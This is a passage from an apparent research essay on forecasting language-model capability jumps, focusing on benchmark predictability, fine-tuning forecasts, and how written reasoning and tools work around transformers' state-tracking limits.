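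A smooth score also doesn't rule out that something new has formed inside the model. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that researchers should reserve the word "emergence" for cases where successful performance comes with new, simpler internal representations. By their definition, the change doesn't have to be abrupt.

### How well benchmark scores can be predicted now

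Broad averages are easier to forecast than single tests. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) cites a 2024 analysis by Owen, who could predict overall BIG-Bench performance from training compute but not performance on individual tasks. This is a problem for the metric view because a dangerous capability is more like an individual task than a broad average.

Loss is part of the trouble because it depends on the text used to measure it. Lourie and colleagues used a question-answering test called CoQA to compare models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. The collection that looked better changed when they measured loss on a set of computer programs instead of C4. A forecaster who extends the wrong curve may therefore fail even to rank two models correctly.

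Poorly tuned small models are another cause. *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied the number of combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, tried at each size. Trying 4 or 16 combinations gave no usable curve, 64 gave a visible but imprecise one, and 256 gave an accurate one. Some scaling laws that seemed to fail at small sizes may therefore have rested on too few trials. But the paper warns that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate the loss, and that a better metric reduces irregular scaling on downstream tasks without eliminating it.

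Newer methods do better by using more detailed information than the average loss:

- *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) replaces general loss with measures based on expert solutions to the target task. Curves fitted to the first 80,000 training steps predicted accuracy at 1.4 million steps with a typical error of 2.4 percentage points, against 5.9 for loss and 5.5 for compute. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likely continuation of a text, every curve fitted the early data well, but the one based on loss later missed by 9 points and the new one by 0.3.
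- The small network in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, by a different Hu and colleagues, reads the losses on individual tokens along with the accuracies from the first 20% of a training run, and predicts the rest. Its 80% uncertainty ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time. Standard curves had about four times as much error on unfamiliar model families as on familiar ones, even though the researchers gave them the true future loss.

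Neither method uses a theory of how the model does the task, so both support the metric view. But they forecast later points in training runs already under way, mostly on established benchmarks. This is quite different from predicting an ability a generation before any model shows it.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* comes closer to forecasting across model generations. For each amount of initial training compute, it estimates the score that 98% of fully trained models stay below, then checks the estimate on models released in the following months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the estimated score was within two percentage points of 98%. On hard mathematics problems, newer models exceeded the estimated score more often than predicted, and it kept rising over time.

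A line fitted to existing models can't account for a new training method, as the paper notes. It would probably have missed GPT-6 Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3, if better training methods and data were the main cause. Continuous measurement makes forecasts more precise while the process that produces models stays the same, but capability jumps may be most likely when that process changes.

### Forecasting a jump by fine-tuning smaller models

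Most of these methods need a model that already shows some sign of the ability. Snell and colleagues studied the harder case, in which every existing model scores at chance and the forecaster wants to predict when a later one will do better.

Their method relies on fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task. A fine-tuned model rises above chance at a higher loss, meaning at an earlier stage of general training, than a model that sees only a few examples in its prompt. More fine-tuning data moves the point earlier still. The researchers describe performance as flat until the loss L falls below a threshold E, and rising in a straight line after that:

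performance = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

They then fit how the threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k · (log D)^a + C

Here A, B, k, a and C are constants. To predict when the ability will appear without fine-tuning, the researchers reduce D to the few examples that fit in an ordinary prompt.

They tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, using only the 3-billion-parameter version to make predictions and the 7- and 13-billion versions to check them. On all four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss. By leaving out the later saved copies of the small model, they measured how far ahead the method could see:

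| Benchmark | Extra training compute before the ability appeared |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

If a developer's training compute quadrupled every year, the best of these would give about a year's warning and the worst less than six months. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's scores from models with a thousandth of the compute, but only for abilities the smaller models already had.

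Another test used a task closer to the frontier of the time. Meta's LLaMA 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters solved 0.04% of the difficult programming problems in the APPS benchmark, and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16%. The method predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this, because Meta didn't train a LLaMA 2 model of that size.

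Fine-tuning is a serious alternative to narrow limits because it can forecast when a jump will come without explaining the mechanism. Snell and colleagues don't know why it works. It might speed up a change that would have happened inside the model anyway, or just bring out an ability that was already there. They tested only transformers that differed mainly in size and amount of data, and they warn that the relationship they found might not hold for a different architecture. Fine-tuning may also be less effective for AI agents, whose tasks combine many skills. To forecast a dangerous capability, a developer would need good training examples and would have to make its current models better at that capability.

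## The case that limits are worked around before they are removed

Besides fine-tuning a model, developers can improve its performance without changing its architecture by letting it reason in writing, training it to reason for longer, or connecting it to tools such as a code interpreter or an external memory. The limit on state tracking applies to a single pass, and deployed systems rarely have to answer in one pass. On the third view, a forecaster who waits for single-pass test results to change therefore gets no warning.

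### What written steps add

In the cup puzzle, a model that writes down the ball's position after each swap only has to work out one swap per pass. The written position enters the network at the first layer on the next pass, so each pass starts from the result of the previous one.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much power this adds. The answer depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input, n:

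| Written steps | Steps if n = 1,000 (rough scale) | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Problems that a shallow, highly parallel computation can solve, which probably excludes state tracking in general |
| About log n | 10 | At most slightly more |
| About n | 1,000 | Every state-tracking problem with a fixed number of possible states |
| About n² | 1,000,000 | Also whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another |
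| Any fixed power of n | Varies | Every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a power of n |

In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each step of the machine. The proof assumes an idealised form of attention and a small change to a standard component. The claims about what a single pass can't do rest on unproven conjectures that most complexity theorists believe. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large model for the number of passes in the last row is probably impractical.

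Other researchers reached similar results. Merrill and Sabharwal cite Feng and colleagues, who found earlier in 2023 that a chain of thought lets transformers solve an arithmetic problem that they probably can't solve without one. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer can imitate any circuit of T logic gates by writing T steps. One of its examples is tracking five objects as they are rearranged, which is the cup puzzle with five cups. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer that can write as much as it needs can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can.

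### Whether models can learn to use them

These proofs establish only that a transformer with suitable parameters exists, not that training will find them. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved that a one-layer transformer can learn to track state in writing through gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors. This holds even for the rearrangement problems thought to be unsolvable in a single pass.

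How far the skill extends beyond the training examples depends on the problem. On a dial with six positions, exactly one turn leads from any position to any other, and a model trained on short sequences of turns can also follow much longer ones. With rearrangements of five objects, many different moves take an object from one given place to another. This spreads the model's attention over irrelevant parts of the text, so it can handle sequences only a constant factor longer than those in training. Self-training overcomes this limit by having the model write out solutions to longer problems and train on them, after which it can solve problems twice as long again. Seven rounds would take it from 8 moves to 1,024.

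The experiments in the same paper agree with the theory, but other small models have done much worse. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026), transformers trained on modular arithmetic (which works like the dial) scored at chance on sequences twice as long as the longest in training. In some settings, this happened even with a chain of thought. Huang and colleagues' proof covers a model with one layer and no information about token positions, so it may not carry over to ordinary designs.

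Large language models benefit from writing out intermediate steps. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 and other older or smaller models did much worse once a problem reached a depth of two updates. GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 held up at greater depths, particularly with a chain of thought. The content of the written steps also matters. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that accuracy on chains of operations fell consistently when the steps left out the remaining operations and the current input. In the cup puzzle, a model can answer a question about the ball by writing only the ball's position at each step, but it needs to write the full arrangement each time to answer a question about all five cups.

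### Reasoning models as a retrospective test

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on September 12, 2024, eleven months after Merrill and Sabharwal's paper. We can therefore ask whether knowing about the limit would have helped a forecaster.

The theory was right about the direction of progress. According to the theory, transformers that answer immediately cannot solve many sequential problems, but a chain of thought about as long as the input gets around this limit. Merrill and Sabharwal also suggested that reinforcement learning might help models use a chain of thought, and OpenAI later trained its reasoning models this way. But they didn't forecast when gains would come or how large they would be. Their theorems couldn't have supplied either forecast, because they cover which problems are solvable in principle, not how often a real model will solve them or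 when a developer will pay for the training. The workaround was already known, since Wei and colleagues had reported in 2022 that asking for a chain of thought helped large models.

The gain was large. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 scores 130 and GPT-5 from August 2025 scores 150. The best score rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and by 14 points a year among reasoning models. Reasoning models also started with a jump. In mid-September 2024 their trend line stood at 137.3, compared with 132.6 for non-reasoning models, a gap worth almost nine months of growth at the earlier rate. By June 2026 the reasoning trend had reached 162, while the non-reasoning trend would have reached only about 144 if it had continued. Roughly 5 points of that 18-point gap came from the initial jump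 and 13 from faster growth.

The date of the change is less certain than these figures suggest. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, estimated that progress accelerated from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year in April 2024. Its 90% interval for the date ended in August 2024, before any reasoning model was out. This is probably because the method required the two trend lines to meet, so it could not represent a sudden jump and would tend to place the change too early. The two lines in the later analysis, extended backwards, cross in about February 2024.

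Written steps also can't be credited with the whole gain, because developers began using more computing power per answer, more reinforcement learning and long written reasoning within the same few months. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which makes this point, found an acceleration on three of four measures, all three concentrated in mathematics and programming. The exception was WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. That might mean the gains depend on conditions that developers train for, but WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a change.

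Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek allow a cleaner comparison. DeepSeek-R1, released less than a month after DeepSeek-V3, is a version of V3 trained to reason in writing. V3 scores 133.1 on the index and R1 scores 139.7, a difference of about a year's growth at the old rate. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, R1's total training compute was only about 18% higher than V3's. Sinha and colleagues tested both models on their running-total task, asking for many additions in a single turn. Without written reasoning, V3 couldn't reliably manage more than six, while R1 managed over 100. Both models have the same architecture, so a forecaster waiting for a new architecture to remove the limit would have missed the change.

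Sinha and colleagues also tried giving models more computation in parallel, by taking a majority vote over many separate answers. This helped only slightly, which fits the theory because the model still uses the same number of layers for each answer.

### Two hundred swaps

Suppose a puzzle has five cups, a ball under one of them, and a list of 200 swaps. A model that can't follow the swaps in a single pass will be right about 20% of the time, little better than guessing.

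A model that can write out its work might record the full arrangement after every swap. At ten tokens a line, 200 swaps would take 2,000 tokens. If the model had a 99% chance of getting each line right and made no corrections, it would finish without a mistake only 13% of the time. At 99.9% per line, it would do so 82% of the time.

If it can run code, it needs only a few lines:

```
cups = [1, 0, 0, 0, 0]        # the ball starts under cup 0
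for a, b in swaps:
    cups[a], cups[b] = cups[b], cups[a]
print(cups.index(1))
```

The model still has to copy the list of swaps correctly, or load it from a file, but the program tracks the ball. The program works equally well for 200 swaps or 200,000. An evaluator who tested only the single pass would record a failure, even though the system gets the answer right nearly every time.

Something close to this happened in a dispute over reasoning models. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested five of them on puzzles of increasing size. Accuracy fell gradually and then collapsed to almost zero, and near the point of collapse the models began to write less as the puzzles got harder. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time. With 15 disks the shortest solution has 32,767 moves, so writing them out would take over 160,000 tokens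 even at five tokens a move. A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), asked models for a program that prints the moves instead. Claude Opus 4, o3 and others did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. The test was preliminary, and the models may have remembered the recursive solution, which is in many programming textbooks. Still, a count of correctly written moves would have badly underestimated what they could do with a computer to run the program.

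A tool can also serve as memory. In *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (2026), two models played a deduction game with an external table of the remaining possibilities. The table improved play overall, though it helped one model's deductions less than the other's.

### What workarounds cost and where they fail

Defenders of narrow limits as indicators can reply that working around a limit takes extra computation. For some problems, the written reasoning must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input, however capable the model is. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves this for deciding whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s, and notes that some systems have used millions of tokens on a single task. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) proves it for three more problems, including whether a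 path connects two points in a network. Both results concern simplified models of attention, so the exact bounds may not apply to real systems. If they roughly do, a model without the limit could do the same work with far less computation, and an attacker with a fixed amount of computing power could make many more attempts.

Written reasoning can also break down on long problems. According to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and two other recent models fell to chance accuracy on harder state-tracking problems once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

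Programs don't have this weakness, but someone has to turn the problem into a program first. That is easy for a list of swaps but much harder for a long negotiation in which people change their minds, because most of the work is deciding what counts as an update. Sinha and colleagues similarly argue that much reasoning is too fuzzy to hand over to a tool, and that calling the right tools in the right order itself takes reliable execution. Models may also use their tools badly. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) studied six models that could call tools to examine images. They often ignored what the tool returned, or used it without a sensible plan, and a minority of well-judged attempts accounted for most of the gain in accuracy.

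Training is also a workaround, and it works best where a computer can check the answer. The experts interviewed for *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a summary by the UK government's AI Security Institute, thought performance on hard-to-verify tasks lagged behind performance in mathematics and coding. This fits the pattern in Epoch AI's data.

A limit can therefore affect the order in which capabilities arrive, even if it never permanently blocks any of them. Capabilities that allow long written reasoning, programs and automatic checking should come first, and those that need the operation done quickly, cheaply or on messy material should come later. Much cyberattack work is in the first group, since software can check whether an exploit works. For such a capability, a single-pass test is likely to give warning too late.

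### Testing each limit under three conditions

Evaluators can deal with much of this by giving a model the same problems three times:

| Condition | What the model may do | What a change in the result indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | Answer at once, with no intermediate text | The limit itself has moved |
| Written reasoning | Write as much as a set budget allows | The model can go further on its own, at a known cost |
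| Tools | Also run programs and store notes | The deployed system can go further |

It helps to report a length instead of a pass or fail. Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176, a difference that a test with 50 additions would have hidden. The researchers caution that a running total can in theory be worked out in parallel, so swaps are a better test of a limit on sequential steps. Evaluators should also record how many tokens a model uses, because one that needs half as many as its predecessor has made progress even if the length is unchanged.

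The results are more informative together than separately. If a model fails in all three conditions, a capability that depends on the operation is probably still out of reach. If it fails the single pass but succeeds with tools, the limit no longer offers protection wherever a program can do the tracking, and a forecaster should look for another bottleneck. If the single-pass result rises while the other two stay high, that suggests greater efficiency more than a new capability.

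Developers may train on the tests that measure a limit. The online essay *Current Limitations of LLMs* (July 2026) treats progress on the remaining weaknesses as a sign of how soon very powerful AI will arrive. A commenter objected that once a test becomes well known, laboratories train for it and it stops reflecting general ability. The essay's author replied that if a year of attention is enough to fix any weakness, that is important information in itself.

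## State tracking: the limit and how far models have moved past it

State tracking has the most complete theory of any narrow limit on language models. In the 1980s, mathematicians worked out how hard the underlying problem is. Since then, researchers have proved when a transformer can solve it in a single pass, trained small models to compare their behavior with the proofs, and tested several generations of commercial models. State tracking should therefore be able to serve as a leading indicator of capability jumps if any narrow limit can.

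### The shell game as a word problem

Put balls A to E under five cups and make four swaps:

| Swap | Cup 1 | Cup 2 | Cup 3 | Cup 4 | Cup 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | C | D | E |
| Cups 1 and 3 | C | B | A | D | E |
| Cups 3 and 5 | C | B | E | D | A |
| Cups 2 and 4 | C | D | E | B | A |
| Cups 1 and 2 | D | C | E | B | A |

Ball A ends under cup 5. The order matters: if the second swap came before the first, ball A would end under cup 3.

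Mathematicians call this a word problem. The "word" is a sequence of updates, and solving it means finding the single update that has the same effect as the whole sequence:

m₁ · m₂ · … · mₖ = m

Five objects have 120 possible rearrangements, which together form a group called S5. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) contrast S5 with a light switch, where the only updates are "flip" and "do nothing". The order of these updates doesn't matter, only whether the number of flips is odd or even. They also prove that tracking the pieces in a chess game can be as hard as tracking rearrangements of five objects, if the record of each move gives only its starting and ending squares.

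A solver can combine swaps instead of following them one at a time. In the example, the first two swaps together move the ball in cup 1 to cup 5, the one in cup 5 to cup 3, and the one in cup 3 to cup 1. The last two move the ball in cup 1 to cup 2, the one in cup 2 to cup 4, and the one in cup 4 to cup 1. Combining the two results gives the answer for all four swaps. With 1,000 swaps, a solver can combine neighbouring pairs, then pairs of pairs, and finish in ten rounds. This suits a transformer, because each layer processes all the tokens at once. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) found that models trained on rearrangements learn methods of this kind. In some cases, they first check whether the overall rearrangement is odd or even, which rules out some of the possible answers.

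The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers has too few layers once the sequence is long enough. It could handle sequences of any length only if a better method needed the same number of rounds at every length.

### TC0 and NC1

Whether such a method exists is a question about circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates between its input and its output. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input, using a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of the input length. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and some are threshold gates, which output 1 when at least k of their inputs are 1. NC1 is the class of problems that circuits can solve when each gate takes only two inputs but the depth can grow with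 the logarithm of the input length. NC1 contains everything in TC0. Most complexity theorists believe that it also contains problems outside TC0, but nobody has proved it.

The argument about transformers has three steps:

1. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that TC0 circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers, provided that the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length.
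2. Barrington proved in the 1980s that S5 is one of the hardest problems in NC1. If TC0 circuits could solve it, they could solve every problem in NC1.
3. A fixed-depth transformer that solved S5 at every length would therefore make TC0 and NC1 equal.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, applied this reasoning to a wide range of tracking problems. They call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the sequence. They proved that shortcuts of logarithmic depth always exist, and that fixed-depth shortcuts exist for every problem that breaks down into counters and simple memory units. Rearrangements of three or four cups break down in this way, but those of five do not. A three-cup game is therefore in TC0, however hard it may look. Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*,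 give an example in code: x, y and z start at 0, 1 and 2, and the program swaps x with y, y with z, and x with y again. (The final value of x is 2.)

Experiments often use A5, the group of 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps, because it is the smallest group that is this hard to track. Merrill and colleagues found that transformers needed more layers to track A5 as sequences got longer, while a simple recurrent network, which updates a stored state at every token, needed only one layer at every length tested. The transformers also needed more layers for another 60-element group, even though tracking it is theoretically in TC0. Shakerinava and colleagues found a similar gap between what a different architecture can do in theory and what it learns in training.

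### What a fixed number of layers can do

The theorem rules out a perfect solution at every length. It allows a transformer to be perfect up to some length, and to be right most of the time after that. To turn this into numbers, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a transformer can track any finite state over n updates if its number of layers d is at least

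4 · ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

where the brackets mean rounding up. They also trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million A5 sequences each, and recorded the longest sequence on which the best model of each depth was at least 95% accurate. The results were close to the line

d = 4.8 · log₂ n − 15.8

so each doubling of the length took about five extra layers. The two formulas give these lengths:

| Layers | Updates guaranteed by the proof | Updates from the measured line |
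|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 23 |
| 24 | 16 | about 310 |
| 32 | 64 | about 1,000 (extrapolated) |
| 80 | 262,144 | about 1 million (extrapolated) |

Making the network wider helped much less. With six layers, doubling the width let it track only about seven more updates. If a new generation of models is wider but no deeper, its single-pass limit on hard state tracking should therefore barely change.

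However, these are small models trained only on the task, with the correct state supplied after every update. Liu and colleagues used similar supervision to train transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 tracking problems with 100 updates. On every problem, including S5, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate, but results varied a lot between runs. When the researchers hid some of the intermediate states during training, the transformers could fail to learn S5, while a recurrent network still learned it.

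The solutions were also brittle. On the light-switch problem, accuracy fell when sequences were longer than those in training or contained an unusual number of flips. The transformers had probably learned to count the flips and then check whether the total was odd, which fails on totals they rarely saw in training. Training them to write out each state, with attention weighted towards recent tokens, fixed this.

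### Four classes of state tracking

S5 is an extreme case, and much everyday tracking is simpler. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* sorts tracking problems into four classes, using a theorem from 1965 by Krohn and Rhodes that breaks every finite tracking problem into basic parts, a little like factoring a number into primes. Each class includes the ones before it:

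| Class | Line of code | What the solver needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once | `let x = 4` | The one value that x receives |
| Reassignment by value | `x = 2`, after an earlier `x = 4` | The latest value assigned to x |
| Self-reference | `x = x + 5` | The combined effect of all the changes to x |
| Swaps | `x, y = y, x` | Which other variables the value has passed through |

In the second class, a model can ignore everything except the last assignment to x, which attention is well suited to finding. In the third, it has to combine many updates, but it can do this for each variable separately and often in any order. Swaps rule this out, because after x and y swap, the value of x depends on the earlier history of y and of any variables y had swapped with.

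If TC0 and NC1 differ, a fixed-depth transformer can't solve the last class at every length. Theoretical predictions for the other classes depend on how researchers idealise the model. A transformer that does all its arithmetic in a fixed number of bits can handle the first class and, under some rounding rules, part of the second. A transformer with simplified attention and precision that grows with the input can handle exactly the first three. Real models are somewhere between these two idealisations, so forecasters have to rely on tests for the middle two classes.

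### How StateBench works

The same paper introduces StateBench, a set of tracking problems with 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables and between 8 and 64,000 updates. A generator first writes a sequence that mixes swaps with assignments of fixed values. It then rewrites that sequence to produce a matching problem in each of the easier classes. If x is 4 and y is 7, a single swap becomes:

| Class | Updates | Result |
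|---|---|---|
| Swaps | `t = x; x = y; y = t` | x = 7, y = 4 |
| Self-reference | `x = x + 3; y = y - 3` | x = 7, y = 4 |
| Reassignment by value | `x = 7; y = 4` | x = 7, y = 4 |
| Write-once | `x = 4; y = 7` | x = 4, y = 7 |

The four versions have the same number of variables and the same update positions, so they work much like a minimal pair. If a model solves the by-value version but fails the swap version, input length alone is unlikely to explain the failure. However, swaps among two or four variables are in theory no harder than self-reference, because only rearrangements of five or more objects are as hard as S5. Only the problems with 8 or 16 variables therefore fully test the theoretical limit.

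Each problem also comes in six text formats: program code, instructions for filling in a spreadsheet, painting cubes, people moving between rooms, coloured status lights, and "magic numbers" hidden in an essay. The last format imitates RULER, a test of how well models use long inputs. Models either pick the final state from five options, where random guessing would score 20%, or write it out themselves.

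### Models trained on the task

The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters on StateBench problems of 8 to 256 updates, then tested them on problems of up to 64,000. Transformers learned the easier classes at the training lengths. With one common way of encoding token positions, they stayed accurate up to roughly ten times the training length before accuracy fell. Without any position encoding, accuracy began to fall as soon as the problems were longer than those in training. None of the transformers fully learned swaps, even at the training lengths.

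That seems to contradict Liu and colleagues' result of over 99% on S5. The difference in training probably explains much of the gap. Liu and colleagues showed their models the correct state after every update, while the StateBench models saw the updates followed by the final state. Liu and colleagues also reported the best of 20 runs.

Models with recurrent layers, alone or mixed with attention, did much better. They handled the first three classes almost perfectly at up to 250 times the training length. They learned swaps at the training lengths, and the best versions kept working up to about ten times that length.

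### Open models trained on ordinary text

Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion parameters, did well on write-once problems and scored about 90% on reassignment by value. On swaps, both it and a version with recurrent layers scored at chance at every length, although small models with such layers had learned swaps when trained on them directly.

Limited depth can't fully explain why Olmo 3 failed on problems with only eight updates. By Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, a transformer with 32 layers, a common number for a model of this size, is deep enough to track 64 updates exactly. More likely, ordinary text provided too little training signal for the model to learn the method. A developer could therefore greatly improve single-pass tracking through training alone, and outside forecasters would have little warning.

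The 90% is also a best case, because the researchers reported each model's highest score across the six formats.

### Frontier models

StateBench's most recent results are for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released in September 2026. They did well on write-once problems and reassignment by value, but on self-reference and swaps they fell to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The benchmark typically uses 15 to 25 tokens per update, so this is very roughly 400 to 4,000 updates.

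These models had to write out the final state instead of choosing among five, so their scores are not directly comparable with Olmo 3's. If an answer is marked correct only when every variable is right, their scores are also as sensitive to small errors as any exact-match score.

Neither the paper nor its appendix states how much reasoning the models could write or whether they could run code, which is a bigger problem for using the result as an indicator. A model with a code interpreter could solve most of these problems with a short program, so the failures suggest that the models had no such tool or didn't use it. If they could reason in writing, the result measures how reliably they carry out many steps. If they had to answer immediately, the result is about the single-pass limit, and tracking the state correctly through hundreds of updates would be remarkable. The paper describes them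 as reasoning models, which makes written reasoning more likely.

*EnvSimBench* (2026) found a similar split between easy and hard tracking on a more practical task, and this time the researchers did specify that reasoning was switched on. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to predict how an environment would respond to an action and what its configuration would then be. They got the configuration right 99% to 100% of the time when the action left the environment unchanged, but only 19% to 25% of the time when it changed something. Their overall scores of 39% to 43.5% imply that about a quarter of the cases involved no change, so a program that always copied the old configuration would have scored about 25%.

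### How much of this matters for real code

State tracking is linked to dangerous capabilities mostly through code, so it matters which classes real programs need. The StateBench researchers looked for evidence by measuring sensitivity, the share of steps in a program at which changing a variable could change the final output. In their own problems, the median was 0.08 for the two easier classes and about 0.75 for the two harder ones. They then measured programs from CruxEval, a test of whether models can predict what short Python functions return. Many of these had very high or very low sensitivity, and fewer were in between.

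They conclude that understanding ordinary code often takes the harder kinds of tracking. This is plausible, but high sensitivity doesn't distinguish self-reference from swaps. For example, a loop that adds up a list would score high without swapping anything. CruxEval functions are also short, so a model that loses track after 400 updates could still follow all of them. And a person looking for a flaw in a large program rarely follows every assignment from start to finish.

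### Earlier generations

In the best-known test of earlier models, the model reads what seven boxes contain, then reads 1 to 12 operations that change the contents, and has to state what is in each box at the end (*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, 2024). Kim and Schuster introduced the test in 2023. They found that models trained only on text failed completely, even with 175 billion parameters, and that the first to succeed was GPT-3.5, which had also trained heavily on code. Later work found the ability in open models with 13 billion parameters after 500 billion extra tokens of code, and in models with 7 billion after 2 trillion. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) still describes pretrained transformers' ability on the test as limited, although the earlier results looked like a clear case of emergence through training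 on code.

The boxes test is easier than the shell game because its operations name the object being moved. After an operation such as moving the glass from Box 6 to Box 4, a model can often answer by finding the last sentence about the glass. Merrill and colleagues point out that this format isn't as hard as S5. A version in which five people trade coins would be as hard as S5, because the text wouldn't name the coin that changes hands in each trade.

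*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* comes closer to the shell game. In one of its tasks, one person holds an apple, another holds a banana and a third holds nothing, and they swap what they are holding up to ten times. Guessing gives 33% accuracy.

| Model | No swaps | 1 swap | 2 swaps | 3 swaps | 5 swaps | 10 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 62% | 45% | 25% | 31% | 38% |
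| GPT-3.5, asked to reason in writing | 100% | 84% | 47% | 39% | 35% | 36% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% | 58% | 38% | 32% | 24% |
| Llama 3 70B, asked to reason in writing | 100% | 100% | 72% | 86% | 82% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each figure is based on only 50 problems, so differences of ten points may be chance. The gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o is far larger than that, and someone watching this test would have reported that the limit was gone.

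GPT-4o's score is weak evidence of what it could do in a single pass, because it was apparently working through the swaps in text by default. It wrote longer answers to problems with more swaps whether or not the researchers had asked for reasoning. The correlation between answer length and number of swaps was 0.91 when they asked and 0.85 when they didn't. For Llama 3 70B, it was 0.79 and 0.35. Llama 3 70B, which wrote less unless asked for reasoning, was near chance by the third swap, even though a fixed-depth transformer could theoretically track a three-person game.

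### How far the format changes the result

Tracking appears in much smaller models when the test uses stories instead of boxes. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, wrote short, natural narratives in which characters move up to four objects between up to four places. They counted a model as correct if it assigned a higher probability to a correct ending than to an incorrect one. The Pythia models' accuracy rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, and matched human accuracy at 410 million. The human participants, who had 40 seconds to read each story, averaged 79% when choosing between answers. Two models with about 70 billion parameters were nearly perfect at every level of complexity.

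Entity tracking therefore appears at 410 million parameters on one test, but on the other it appears only beyond 175 billion for models trained only on text, more than 400 times larger. The stories are easier, with fewer objects and moves. They also don't require the model to write an answer in a fixed format, and *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* reports that smaller models often got the format wrong or left boxes out. Drożdż and Heilbron showed how much the answer format matters by comparing models before and after instruction tuning, which is training to follow requests. Tuning raised scores on written answers by up to 52 percentage points but didn't improve the scores based on probabilities. A forecaster who relied on written answers might have mistaken the effect of instruction tuning for better tracking.

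Wording affects performance even when the underlying problem is identical. On StateBench's write-once problems, small models were almost perfect with the RULER format and close to chance with the spreadsheet format. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, models were better at tracking people who moved a given number of steps along a line than people who swapped places. The models' written answers show that they solved the line problems by adding up each person's moves, which can be done in any order.

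Tracking state in video is harder still. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) showed models clips of a ball hidden under moving cups. Most models were nearly perfect when no cups were swapped, much worse after a single swap, and soon no better than guessing as swaps were added. Two Gemini 3 models failed some clips without swaps because they described swaps that had never happened. Those errors almost disappeared when the question was where the ball started instead of where it ended.

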